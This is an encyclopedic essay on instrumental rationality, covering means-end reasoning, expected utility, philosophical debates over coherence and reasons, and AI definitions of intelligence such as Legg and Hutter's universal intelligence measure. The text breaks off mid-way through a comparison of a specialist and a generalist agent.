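# Instrumental Rationality and General Intelligence: Choosing Means to Ends

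## Ends, means and how a means is chosen

Instrumental rationality is skill in choosing means that serve one's ends, whatever those ends are. Philosophers treat it as part of practical rationality, which is rationality in action and decision, and some hold that practical rationality consists of nothing else. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, gives it a precise form. Many writers on artificial intelligence take general intelligence to be this skill applied across many problems and environments.

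### The vocabulary

An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, an animal or a program, and its environment is everything it acts on and receives observations from. An outcome is one way things may turn out. An end, or goal, is an outcome the agent is trying to bring about, which takes more than wishing for it. Aristotle observed in *Nicomachean Ethics* that people can wish for immortality, or for a particular athlete to win, but choose only what they think they could achieve by their own efforts. In *Instrumental Rationality*, the philosopher Jonathan Way gives the example of someone who wants to finish a paper tonight and also wants to see the last showing of a film. She can't do both, so she will fail to take the means to one of them. This isn't irrational if she only wants to do both, but it would be if she intended to.

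An action is something the agent does, a plan is a sequence of actions settled in advance, and a policy is a rule for which action to take in each situation. Any of these is a means if it helps bring about an end. In everyday speech "means" often refers to tools or money, but philosophers usually have in mind the use of the tool. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a means can cause the end, form part of it, meet a precondition for it, or prevent something that would have prevented it. If someone has a plane to catch, the ride to the airport helps cause her to catch it, walking through the gate is part of catching it, checking in meets a precondition, and a second alarm clock guards against oversleeping. A means may give the end only some chance of coming about.

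A means is necessary if the end cannot come about without it, and sufficient if taking it ensures the end. Reaching the gate before it closes is necessary for catching a flight, but no particular way of getting to the airport is necessary. Strictly sufficient means are rare outside mathematics and games, because something can usually go wrong, such as a train breaking down or a road flooding. An optimal means is the best one available, judged by everything that matters to the agent, including its chance of success, the resources it uses and its side effects.

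A means can easily have one of these properties without the others. Way holds that instrumental rationality requires people to take any necessary means and some sufficient means, but that the choice among sufficient means depends on much more than efficiency. Flying may be the best way to get from London to Paris, but a traveller may still do better to take a slower route that lets her visit friends. A necessary means may also not be worth taking. In a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Jackson and Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He cannot review it without accepting, but if he accepts, he will very probably never write the review. Professor Dispatch receives the same invitation and would very probably write the review if he accepted. Accepting is necessary for both of them, but it looks like a much better idea for Dispatch.

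An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach another. Aristotle opens the *Nicomachean Ethics* with a chain of goals: bridle-making serves riding, and riding serves military strategy, which aims at victory. He argued that people cannot choose everything for the sake of something else, because the chain would then never end and desire would be empty. This argument shows at most that each chain ends in some final goal, not that all chains end in the same one, and an agent may have several final goals. A goal can also be both final and instrumental. Aristotle says that people would choose honour or pleasure even if nothing came of them, but that they also choose them for the sake of happiness.

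Catching a flight is nearly always an instrumental goal. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of making advanced AI do what people want), illustrates this in its entry *Consequentialist cognition* with a traveller who goes to an airport to get to Oxford, not because she especially likes airports.

### The taxi and the train

Suppose a traveller values catching her flight at 100 and missing it at 0. A taxi costs 20 on the same scale and gets her to the airport in time with probability 0.95. A train costs 5 and gets her there in time with probability 0.85. The taxi is more likely to get her there in time, but that alone doesn't make it the better means.

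To answer it she needs two more notions. A utility function is a numerical score of outcomes that represents how strongly an agent prefers each. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome counting in proportion to its probability. For an option *a* with possible outcomes *o*,

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome if the agent takes the option, U(*o*) is the outcome's utility, and the sum runs over all the possible outcomes.

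The value of each outcome here is net of the fare. With the taxi she ends up at 80 if she catches the flight and at −20 if she misses it, so the taxi is worth 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × (−20) = 75. With the train she ends up at 95 or at −5, so the train is worth 0.85 × 95 + 0.15 × (−5) = 80. Staying at home is worth 0. The train is therefore the optimal means, although it fails three times as often as the taxi. The taxi raises her chance of catching the flight by 0.10, which is worth a tenth of the flight's value, or 10, but its fare is 15 higher.

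Ranking the outcomes would not have been enough to choose between the train and the taxi. The traveller would most like to catch the flight cheaply, then to catch it expensively, then to miss it cheaply, and least of all to miss it expensively. If the flight were worth 200 to her instead of 100, her ranking would stay the same, but the taxi would be worth 170 and the train 165, so she should take the taxi. The taxi becomes the better choice once the flight is worth more than 150. The choice depends on how bad it is to miss the flight compared with paying the higher fare, which a ranking doesn't show. This is why, as Arbital notes, a coherent agent that is uncertain about the consequences of its actions needs a utility function and not only a ranking.

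An instrumental goal keeps its value only as long as it serves a further end. Catching the flight is worth 100 to the traveller because of what she is flying for. If she is going to a wedding and the couple call it off, catching the flight is worth nothing to her. The taxi is then worth −20 and the train −5, so she should stay at home.

Choosing by expected utility means comparing an act with the agent's other options, so it also deals with means that contribute to an end without making any difference to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a doctor who is sure to give a patient Drug 1, which will relieve his pain. If she also gave him Drug 2, it would first neutralise Drug 1 and then combine with it into a third drug that would relieve the pain. Drug 2 would be among the causes of the relief, and in that sense a means to it. But relief is certain either way, so giving Drug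 2 adds no expected utility, and the slightest drawback is enough to rule it out.

### Why policies matter

So far the traveller has had to choose without knowing whether the train is on time. Its 0.85 chance of success is an average over two cases. With probability 0.8 the train is on time and always gets her to the flight. With probability 0.2 it is late and gets her there with probability only 0.25. Suppose that a board at the station shows which is the case, that reading it doesn't lower her utility, and that she can still get a taxi afterwards with the same fare and the same chance of success. The expected utilities are then as follows.

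| | Train on time (probability 0.8) | Train late (probability 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the train | 95 | 20 |
| Take the taxi | 75 | 75 |

A traveller who must decide before seeing the board has to pick a whole row, which gives her 80 for the train or 75 for the taxi, but if she looks first, she can pick the larger number in each column. The policy of taking the train if it is on time and the taxi if not is worth 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 75 = 91. It gets her onto the flight with probability 0.99, higher than with the taxi alone, at an average cost of 8. Seeing the board is therefore worth 91 − 80 = 11 to her, and she should be willing to give up anything less than that to see it.

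The gain comes from letting her action depend on what she observes. If the board showed the same message every day, she could do no better than always taking her best single action. If the message were informative but the taxi were better in both situations, she would also gain nothing, because she would take the taxi whatever the message.

Two situations and two actions make four policies. Two of these ignore the board, one uses it sensibly, and the fourth, which is worth 64, perversely takes the taxi when the train is on time and the train when it is late. Four policies are easy to compare, but the number grows very quickly. Ten yes-or-no observations make 1,024 possible situations, and with only two actions in each, the number of policies has more than 300 digits. No agent works through a list that long, which is why AI researchers need clever search algorithms and why the time an agent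 spends deliberating must be weighed against the benefit of a better choice.

### Reasoning forwards and backwards

The traveller in the calculation above works forwards from the actions open to her. She predicts the outcomes of each, scores them and picks the best action. A chess program that looks far ahead does the same when it chooses a move by predicting the results of that move and the opponent's replies. On Arbital, "consequentialist" means any reasoner that selects policies on the basis of their predicted consequences. In ethics the word refers to a theory of right and wrong, but here it implies no moral view, so it can apply to a chess program.

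Expecting the traveller to take the train because it serves her better involves assumptions that are easy to overlook. It assumes that she can forecast what each option leads to, that her forecasts favour the train, that she prefers outcomes in the way described, and that she acts on those forecasts and preferences. If she has never heard of the train, or does not know how often it runs late, there is no basis for the prediction.

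Forward reasoning also needs a list of options to start from, and the agent is not given one. At any moment the traveller could buy a hat, phone her sister or walk north, but nearly all such actions are irrelevant to her flight. Backward chaining is one way to find the few that are relevant. The agent starts from the end, asks what would be likely to bring it about, and repeats the question for each answer until it reaches something it can do now. To be in Oxford tonight, the traveller must be on the plane. To be on the plane, she must get to the airport and be at the gate before it closes. She could take a train or a taxi there, and knowing whether the train is on time would help her choose, so she looks at the board.

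Aristotle described this procedure in Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He wrote that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. Doctors, orators and statesmen take their end as given and consider how to reach it. If several means would do, they look for the one that reaches it most easily and best. If there is only one, they ask how to bring that one about, and by what means, until they come to a first step. He compared the process to the analysis of a geometrical construction and noted that the last step in the analysis is the first in the execution. If the search leads to something impossible, such as a need for money that they cannot get, people give it up. Deliberation also relies on facts that people learn by perception, such as whether this thing is bread, and someone who deliberated about those too would never stop.

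Backward chaining saves a great deal of effort, but it finds means without comparing them. Starting from "get to the airport", it finds both the taxi and the train. Aristotle's standard, "most easily and best", requires a comparison but gives no way to make one when the results are uncertain. A chain can also be sound at every step and still defeat its own purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Ryan Millsap with the example of Kenny, who needs to bake both bread and cake for a Marie Antoinette display. Baking a giant loaf would give him the bread, but it would use all the flour and leave none for the cake. Kenny would notice this only by running the plan forwards and checking the result against his whole end. The two methods work best together, with backward chaining to propose means and forward reasoning to compare them.

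### Where the idea comes from

Aristotle held that people deliberate about means and not about ends, and much of the later debate is about whether he was right. David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), argued that people use reason to discover causes and effects, while their ends come from the passions. Immanuel Kant, in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), introduced the hypothetical imperative, which presents an action as good for some further purpose, and contrasted it with the categorical imperative of morality, which commands without reference to any further end. He counted rules of skill among the hypothetical imperatives. These rules leave open whether the end is good, so a physician's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's for killing someone are of equal value in this respect,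 since each serves its purpose perfectly. In a remark that now reads like a comment on general intelligence, Kant added that parents cannot know what ends their children will have later in life, so they have them taught many things to make them skilled in the means to all sorts of ends.

In the seventeenth century, the French theologian Antoine Arnauld described a quantitative rule for choosing between actions with uncertain results. In the twentieth, Frank Ramsey and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory of utility a firmer mathematical basis. Way notes that many philosophers understand expected utility theory as a way of developing the old idea that instrumental rationality consists in satisfying one's desires as far as possible.

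Means-end reasoning reached AI in the field's first years. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) presented the program that became known as the General Problem Solver. It used means-ends analysis, a close relative of backward chaining. The program finds the difference between the present state and the desired one, then looks for something that reduces it. If an obstacle stands in the way, removing it becomes a new goal. In the usual illustration, a parent wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, and a car reduces distance, but the car will not start without a new battery, so the parent's next goal is to get a repair shop to fit one. In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1976) wrote that computer scientists measure a system's intelligence by its "ability to achieve stated ends in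 the face of variations, difficulties and complexities".

That measure assumes answers to three questions on which philosophers and AI researchers still disagree. One is why it is rational to take the means to one's ends, and whether it is still rational when the end is immoral, like the poisoner's.

Another question is whether general intelligence is the same skill of choosing means to ends, applied across domains. Arbital treats the ability to trace consequences from one domain into another as a critical aspect of human intelligence. For example, a person can choose a chess move to win a game, win the game to win a tournament, and use the prize money to rent a car and drive to the supermarket for milk. Other accounts emphasize how efficiently a system learns, or require that it be able to judge its ends as well as achieve them.

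A system is goal-directed if it acts as it does because of the outcome its action leads to. The traveller qualifies because she forecasts outcomes and compares them. A spider builds webs that catch prey because natural selection favoured spiders whose webs did so, and a program that has learned the video game Pong may just repeat the moves that won before. Both can act without forecasting the results, and accounts of goal-directedness disagree on whether a system must make such forecasts to be goal-directed.

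## What makes it rational to take the means to one's ends

Suppose a madman wants above all to start a nuclear war and intends to do so. He knows that pressing a certain button is sure to start one and that nothing else will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to separate two questions people may have in mind when they ask whether it is rational for him to press the button. The first is whether his attitudes would fit together. They would, because intending to press the button coheres with everything else he wants and believes. The second is whether he has any reason to press it, or ought to. A reason counts in favour of an action, though other reasons may outweigh it, and what someone ought to do is what the reasons support on balance.

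Whether the madman has a reason to press the button depends on where reasons come from. On a desire-based theory, people ought to do whatever would best satisfy their strongest desires, so he ought to press it. On a value-based theory, reasons depend on what is worth achieving, regardless of what a person wants, so presumably he ought not to. Ordinary people can also act coherently without having a reason for what they do. Someone who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin is coherent in reaching for the bottle, but if reasons depend on the facts, she has no reason to drink from it.

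### How reasons pass from ends to means

A reason for an end seems also to be a reason for the means to it. Philosophers call this transmission, and both desire-based and value-based theories can accept it. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) defends a cautious version called the facilitative principle, which holds that anyone with an undefeated reason to do something has reason to carry out any one, but only one, of the plans that would make it possible. Someone with good reason to be in Oxford has reason to drive, take the train or take the bus, but not to do all three.

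These reasons do not depend on which ends a person has adopted. Raz imagines Annabel, who cares only about her career and has no interest in feeding her two-year-old child. She still has reason to feed him, and it would make no sense to say that she has no reason to buy food.

Bolder principles are hard to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six simple ones, which differ in how much passes from the end to the means and in whether the means is necessary or sufficient. This table shows cases that count against each.

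| Principle | Necessary means | Sufficient means |
|---|---|---|
| If one ought to pursue the end, one ought to take the means | Procrastinate | Alaska, second drug |
| A reason for the end is an equally strong reason for the means | Procrastinate, old don | Hunger, second drug |
| A reason for the end is some reason for the means | Old don | Hunger, second drug |

Suppose someone ought to take a job in Alaska and could either fly there or travel free on a merchant ship. Flying costs more than he would earn, so he ought not to fly, though one might still say that he has some reason to, which the cost outweighs. But killing oneself is a sufficient means of ending hunger pangs, and many people would deny that a hungry person has any reason at all to do it. Necessary means raise a similar problem. Suppose a college needs unanimous approval to improve its policy, and an old don blocks every change.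 Killing him is then a necessary means to a better policy, but it sounds wrong to say that his colleagues have even a weak reason to do so. This case does not threaten the principle that one ought to take the necessary means to what one ought to do, because if improving the policy requires murder, it is no longer true that they ought to improve it.

A defender can reply that these reasons exist but are so heavily outweighed that mentioning them would be misleading. That may explain why talk of a reason to kill the don sounds odd, but it does not explain the case of the doctor's superfluous second drug. A real reason to give the drug would outweigh a small enough cost, yet the slightest drawback rules the drug out, so she seems to have no reason to give it.

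The main difficulty for the principle that people ought to take the necessary means to whatever they ought to do is the case of Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to write a review but will probably never write it even if he accepts. He ought to write it and cannot do so without accepting, but it looks as though he ought to decline. Kiesewetter, in *Instrumental Normativity*, defends the principle. He argues that the objections to it all assume actualism, roughly the view that what people ought to do depends on what they would in fact do. If Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review, and also ought to decline, he cannot do everything he ought to do. White (2016), in *Transmission Failures*, replies that Kiesewetter's defence needs the principle that people can always do everything they ought to, and that we should not accept this principle without qualification.

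Raz's principle avoids much of this trouble because it gives people reason to follow a plan only while the plan has a reasonable chance of working. The cases suggest that the strength of a reason for a means depends on what one must give up for it, its chance of success and what would happen without it. Expected utility calculations take all three into account.

Principles that look harmless one at a time can also have absurd consequences when combined. Suppose a reason to pursue an end is always some reason to take any necessary or sufficient means to it. The traveller has reason to catch her flight. To catch it, she must either catch it or burn her passport, so she has some reason to do one or the other. Burning her passport is sufficient for doing one or the other, so she has some reason to burn her passport. By the same argument, she would have some reason to do anything at all.

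### What coherence requires

Transmission explains why people should take the means to ends that they have reason to pursue. It does not explain what is wrong with a woman in Raz's paper who has resolved to buy a car and knows that she must make an offer to buy it, but says that she never intends to make one. Something has gone wrong whether or not she should buy the car. Way describes a man who decides to pursue an affair with his neighbour's wife even though he knows that he ought not to. Having decided, he still seems to be under some rational pressure to take the means.

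The simplest explanation, that one ought to take the necessary means because one intends the end, faces what philosophers call the bootstrapping objection. It implies that a student who intends to pass a class, and believes that she can pass only by cheating, ought to cheat. As *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) puts the objection, people could create reasons, by an act of will, to do things they otherwise had no reason to do, which is at odds with the role of reasons in guiding choice.

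Many philosophers therefore describe the fault as incoherence. A person is instrumentally incoherent at a given time if, at that time,

- she intends to achieve an end,
- she believes that she will achieve it only if she now intends to take a certain means, and
- she does not intend to take that means.

Each part of this definition excludes cases in which the agent need not be irrational. She must intend the end, not merely want it. She must believe the means to be necessary, because someone who intends to go to Alaska may decline to fly if he plans to go by sea. She must also believe that *intending* the means is necessary. A dentist who knows that she cannot pull a tooth without causing pain need not intend the pain, but she does have to intend to use her instruments. Finally, she must believe that she has to intend the means *now*. A new doctoral student who means to graduate need not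 yet intend to submit the final paperwork, because she can trust herself to form that intention in time. Given all these conditions, opportunities for this kind of incoherence may be rare, as Raz has noted.

### Wide scope and narrow scope

Most philosophers in the debate agree that an incoherent person violates some requirement, but they disagree about what it is. Take a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. There are two ways to state the requirement that applies to him:

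- Narrow scope: *if* he has this intention and this belief, *then he must* intend to kill his rival.
- Wide scope: *he must see to it that*, if he has this intention and this belief, he intends to kill his rival.

Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he must commit a murder to do so. On the narrow-scope reading, he can comply with the requirement only by intending to commit the murder. On the wide-scope reading, he can also comply by giving up his intention to stay in power or by revising his belief that the murder is necessary, because the requirement forbids a combination of attitudes without favouring any one way of escaping it.

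John Broome is the best-known defender of wide scope, and the strongest support for his view comes from a parallel with belief. If one proposition entails another, it is a mistake to believe the first and reject the second. But someone who believes the first does not necessarily ought to believe the second, since the first may be false and the right response may be to give it up. Every proposition also entails itself, so if believing a proposition meant that one ought to believe whatever it entails, people ought to believe everything they already believe. Broome avoids this by applying the "ought" to the whole conditional. His account of means and ends has the same structure, and it explains how someone with a wicked end can be incoherent without being obliged to carry it out.

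Way sets out three difficulties for this account. It treats all the ways of complying alike, although dropping a belief about what an end requires, merely because the means is unwelcome, looks more like wishful thinking than good reasoning. It also leaves open what reason anyone has to comply. And it may not prevent bootstrapping after all. If the student cannot give up her intention to pass or her belief that she must cheat, she can comply only by cheating, so it seems to follow that she ought to cheat.

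Raz extends the bootstrapping objection to the wide-scope account. He argues that a reason to do either of two things is a reason to do each of them until one has done the other. If the ruler has a reason either to give up his end or to take the means, he therefore has some reason to take the means, which is the result the wide-scope account was meant to avoid. The argument depends on the assumption that people have a reason to be coherent. Defenders of the wide-scope account can reject that assumption, but they then have to explain why incoherence is a fault at all.

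Narrow scope has defenders too. Mark Schroeder argues that the bootstrapping principle is true in a subjective sense of "ought", the sense in which someone who reasonably but falsely believes that her glass contains gin ought to take a sip. This fits the feeling that a person who has settled on an end should now take the means to it. The argument is much less convincing for the ruler, whose belief about the murder may be true.

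### The Humean view

According to the Humean view, instrumental rationality is the whole of practical rationality. The view is appealing because it seems to assume so little. Criticising someone's final goals as irrational apparently requires values that hold independently of what anyone wants, and as Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024) explain in *Practical Reason*, it is hard to see where such values fit into a scientific picture of the world. Reasons also have to be able to move people to act, and desires obviously can. People's reasons often seem to differ because their desires do. For example, someone who loves dancing has a reason to go to a dance that someone who hates it lacks.

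James Dreier defends the view by adapting a puzzle by Lewis Carroll. Carroll's Tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but refuses to accept the conclusion. Achilles adds a further premise, that if the others are true then so is the conclusion, and the Tortoise accepts it but still refuses. Adding more premises will never help, because he lacks the disposition to draw the inference. Similarly, someone might have ends and know what they require but never form an intention to do it. Giving her the additional end of being instrumentally rational would not help, because she would not take the means to that end either. Dreier concludes that nobody can give reasons to a person without instrumental rationality, and that all ultimate reasons are instrumental. The first conclusion is plausible, but it does not establish the second, because people could need instrumental rationality to respond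 to any reason and still have ultimate reasons that are not instrumental.

Hume himself was probably not a Humean in this sense. He wrote that someone who would rather let the whole world perish than get a scratch on one finger is not going against reason. But he also held that when people choose means that will not work, strictly speaking only their false belief is unreasonable, not their choice. This leaves no practical irrationality of any kind, so many scholars read him as a sceptic about practical reason. Broome gives an example that this position cannot explain. A man knows that his hotel is on fire and that his only escape is through the open window. He intends to live, yet he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames reach him. He is plainly irrational, although he has no false belief.

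A Humean who wants to call this man irrational has to accept at least one norm. Wallace and Kiesewetter point out that this norm would be objective, since it would apply to the man whether or not he wanted to comply with it. If such a norm is compatible with a scientific picture of the world, it is unclear why others would not be. *Against All Reason?* defends desire-based views by questioning whether the norm exists. It argues that no interpretation of the norm passes both of two tests for a satisfactory norm, one of which is that people must be able to violate it.

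### Korsgaard's Kantian view

Kant wrote that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means within his power, so far as reason has decisive influence on his actions. *The Myth of Egoism* (Korsgaard 1999) and Korsgaard's later work develop this into an account of what willing is. Wanting something may only involve being attracted to it, but willing it is setting oneself to cause it, and the means are the causes available to the agent. Someone who wills an end has therefore committed herself to the means, and if she doesn't take them, she fails by her own standard.

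The account has to leave room for failure, because a principle that nobody could break would only describe how people behave. Korsgaard compares the instrumental principle with the rules of English, which describe what people do in so far as they are speaking English, but which a speaker can still break. She also distinguishes irrationality from error. A man who pours vermouth into white vinegar, thinking the vinegar is vodka, is mistaken about the facts, but nothing is wrong with his will. If every failure to take the means were a mistake of this kind, telling someone that she ought to see a dentist would only predict what she would do if she knew more, like saying that a man who left the office an hour ago ought to be home by now.

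Korsgaard (2008) also argues, in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, that nobody has to take the means to their ends unless there are also ends that they have to adopt. Her reasoning is that if nothing counts in favour of an end, the fact that the end requires something is no reason to do it. In *How We Can Be Free*, Korsgaard (2024) adds that the principle of taking the means to one's ends applies to every rational being, whatever that being wants, just as Kant's moral law does. She concludes that the two principles have the same status, and that people have reason to take the means only when both end and means are morally permissible.

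This argument works against anyone who holds that a transmission principle is the only principle of practical reason, because there would then be no reasons for ends and so nothing to transmit. But Way notes that it doesn't work against a desire-based theory, on which wanting something for its own sake is itself a reason to pursue it. Nor does it refute the claim that rationality consists entirely of coherence, since a wide-scope requirement applies whether or not there is any reason for the end.

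Korsgaard's account of willing has trouble with people who act against their own judgement. She holds that to will an end is to regard it as in some way good. The man pursuing the affair may see nothing good in it, yet he can still be coherent or incoherent about the means. Korsgaard also argues that someone who always let timidity or idleness divert them would never really will anything, and so would not be an agent. That gives people a reason to avoid constant incoherence, but it does not explain what is wrong with a single lapse.

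### Doubts about a separate norm

Niko Kolodny asks what reason anyone has to be coherent as such. Reasons for a belief are evidence that it is true, whereas reasons for an intention show that something is worth doing, and a reason to be coherent would have to bear on both at once. Even if coherent people do better in the long run, that is at most a reason to be disposed to be coherent, not a reason to be coherent on every occasion. Someone can also become coherent by changing the wrong attitude.

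Michael Bratman argues that people have reason to govern themselves and that coherence is part of doing so. Way suggests that it wastes mental effort to keep an end in mind and monitor one's progress towards it while refusing to do what it requires. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, traces the fault to conflicting beliefs. The woman who intends to buy the car believes that she can buy it and that she can do so only if she intends to make an offer, but she knows that she has no such intention. Raz doubts that this conflict explains her irrationality, because the usual harm in believing that something impossible is possible is wasted effort, and she is making no effort.

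Kolodny's own explanation is that the requirement only appears to have authority. When we tell people that they are being incoherent, we point out what they already believe they have reason to do, and the pressure they feel comes from that belief. This fits many cases, but not that of a woman who intends to kill her boss and knows that she ought to abandon the plan. If she then intends to poison the office coffee because she believes it is the only way to kill him, she goes against her own judgement about her reasons but also becomes more coherent. Kolodny's explanation does not account for what she has got right.

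Raz's account handles her case more easily. He holds that failing to take the means to one's ends is a malfunction of the capacities by which people respond to reasons, and that this makes a person a less effective agent. The malfunction can lead to a better result, as when a murderer dithers and his victim escapes, but it is still a defect in the murderer, just as poor eyesight is still a defect in someone who is better off not having seen something.

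Raz also denies that instrumental rationality is a distinct kind of rationality. A teacher may know that she ought to care about her teaching but be too weak-willed to care, or she may care but be too weak-willed to write the comments on essays that good teaching requires. Only the second failure concerns means, but both come from the same weakness. Chronic indecision can likewise interfere with either choosing an end or pursuing it. Raz grants that many animals pursue ends without being able to deliberate about which ends to have, which suggests a simpler and separable capacity. He answers that in humans the ability to reason about ends transforms how the simpler abilities work.

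In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan observes that Raz's objections turned out to be special cases of a wider doubt about whether coherence matters, and adds a doubt specific to means and ends. When someone knocks before entering a friend's room in order to respect her privacy, knocking is what respecting her privacy amounts to on that occasion, not a means of producing a state of affairs in which he has respected it. If much practical reasoning is like this, means-end reasoning covers less of it than philosophers usually suppose.

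Raz's view that the failure is one of effectiveness seems the most defensible of these positions, because it explains the cases of the woman with the coffee and the man on the windowsill without implying that murderers have reasons to murder. It also fits the idea that instrumental rationality is a skill people can exercise whatever the merit of their ends. The view doesn't settle whether this skill can be separated from good judgement about ends, and Raz's example of the teacher shows only that some failures affect both.

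### Why decision theory demands more

The principles above mostly concern necessary means, so they leave most choices open. The traveller choosing between the taxi and the train would be coherent in taking either, since neither is necessary. According to decision theory, she should take the option with the highest expected utility, which in the original example was the train. Decision theory can also help her choose between the ways of satisfying a wide-scope requirement. If the taxi were her only way of catching the flight and it cost 150, coherence would require her to take it or give up the trip. Taking it would have an expected utility of −55 and staying at home 0, so according to decision theory she should give up the trip.

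Maximising the satisfaction of one's desires involves comparing all of one's ends at once, and Korsgaard argues that this goes beyond instrumental reason. The instrumental principle requires people to take the means to their ends, but not to seek the greatest total satisfaction of their desires or to prefer that total to any particular thing they want. Maximising may mean suppressing a very strong desire for the sake of the rest. In her view, it therefore depends on a substantive idea of what is good for a person and needs its own defence.

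Decision theorists can reply that utility is only a way of representing preferences, and that maximising it means choosing consistently with them. But if a theorist infers those preferences entirely from what people choose, then, as Wallace and Kiesewetter warn, almost any behaviour will count as maximising, and a standard that nobody can fail to meet gives no guidance. The theory's axioms make it a real standard. One axiom, for example, requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C as well. People can violate these axioms, so the axioms themselves need justification.

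Even someone with consistent preferences may have good reason not to always maximise expected utility. People who seem perfectly rational often settle for an option that is good enough when they know a better one is available. They treat earlier plans as settled instead of recalculating at every step, and some give more weight to avoiding a bad outcome than expected utility theory allows. Defenders of maximising try to account for such behaviour by describing the outcomes in more detail or by including the time and effort that deliberation takes.

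Decision theory also gives no grounds for criticizing the madman, because pressing the button has the highest expected utility given what he wants. Some of its proponents would count only the desires that a person would keep if calm and well informed, but his desire for war might survive that test. They could exclude it for being objectionable, but as Wallace and Kiesewetter point out, they would then be judging ends by a standard independent of the agent's desires, and so abandoning the Humean view.

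## Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments

Many writers on AI think of intelligence as skill in choosing means, whatever the end, so they would call a madman who wants a nuclear war intelligent if he were very good at bringing one about. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, takes intelligence to be something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He discusses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his pleasures and pains on every day except future Tuesdays, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still reason perfectly about means and so be highly intelligent. He separates intelligence from the rationality of goals because people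 who want to predict what a powerful system will do need to know how well it can pursue its goals, even if they are irrational or immoral. This separation is the basis of his orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reached a similar view by comparing psychologists' definitions of intelligence. Robert Sternberg, for instance, defined it as skill in achieving whatever one wants to attain in life. Legg and Hutter found that many definitions describe an individual who interacts with an environment, succeeds by the standard of some goal, and copes with situations that nobody could fully anticipate. They define intelligence as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". A definition signed by 52 experts lists abilities such as reasoning,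 planning and learning from experience. Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of such abilities, and they allow that a machine might succeed through others that humans lack.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell likewise considers a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", where optimisation means steering the world towards outcomes one prefers.

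Most of these definitions add breadth to instrumental rationality. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, was very good at choosing means to one end in one environment. Legg and Hutter note that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

### From the definition to a formula

Legg and Hutter turn their definition into a number. They start with a loop in which the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two 50-cent coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. The possible actions are 0, 1 and 2, the observation is how the coins land, and the reward is both coins, worth a dollar, for a right guess and nothing for a wrong one. With fair coins the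 best policy is always to guess 1, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

The goal is part of the environment, because the environment determines what earns a reward. Legg and Hutter compare this to training an animal. Trainers can't explain to a dog what it should do, so they give it treats. In one sense the dog's goal is always to get treats, but the trainer can make the treats depend on fetching a stick or solving a puzzle. Similarly, every agent has the goal of maximising reward, and has to discover what that involves in each environment.

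The value V(π, μ) of a policy π in an environment μ is the expected total reward for an agent that follows π there. Adding up rewards requires deciding how much later ones count. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle. Another explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1 per cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent has about 90 and the second has 36, but after 1,000 cycles the first has about 900 and the second has 936. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a discount rate by admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Any preference for early rewards is then part of the environment.

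Legg and Hutter include every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all have the same positive weight if the total is to be finite. They give simpler environments more weight, in keeping with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, if an intelligence test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, even though a fourth-degree polynomial fits the four numbers equally well and continues with 58.

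The complexity K(μ) of an environment is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. This is its Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it, while a typical random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment has weight 2^(−K(μ)). The universal intelligence of a policy is then

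Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all the computable environments.

The formula measures good choices more than good luck because it averages over environments. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks about each, "Yes or no?" Players who answer yes get the note, and those who answer no lose it. By the thirteenth note any intelligent player will be answering yes, but the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A player too dull to have noticed the pattern might say no and survive. This environment has less weight in the average than one in which yes always pays, because the special rule for the thirteenth note makes it take longer to describe.

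### A specialist and a generalist

Suppose there are only three environments. A specialist scores 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in each of the others, while a generalist scores 0.7 in all three. The table shows their totals under two assignments of complexity.

| Complexities | Weights | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.4875 | 0.6125 |
| 1, 4, 4 | 0.5, 0.0625, 0.0625 | 0.4625 | 0.4375 |

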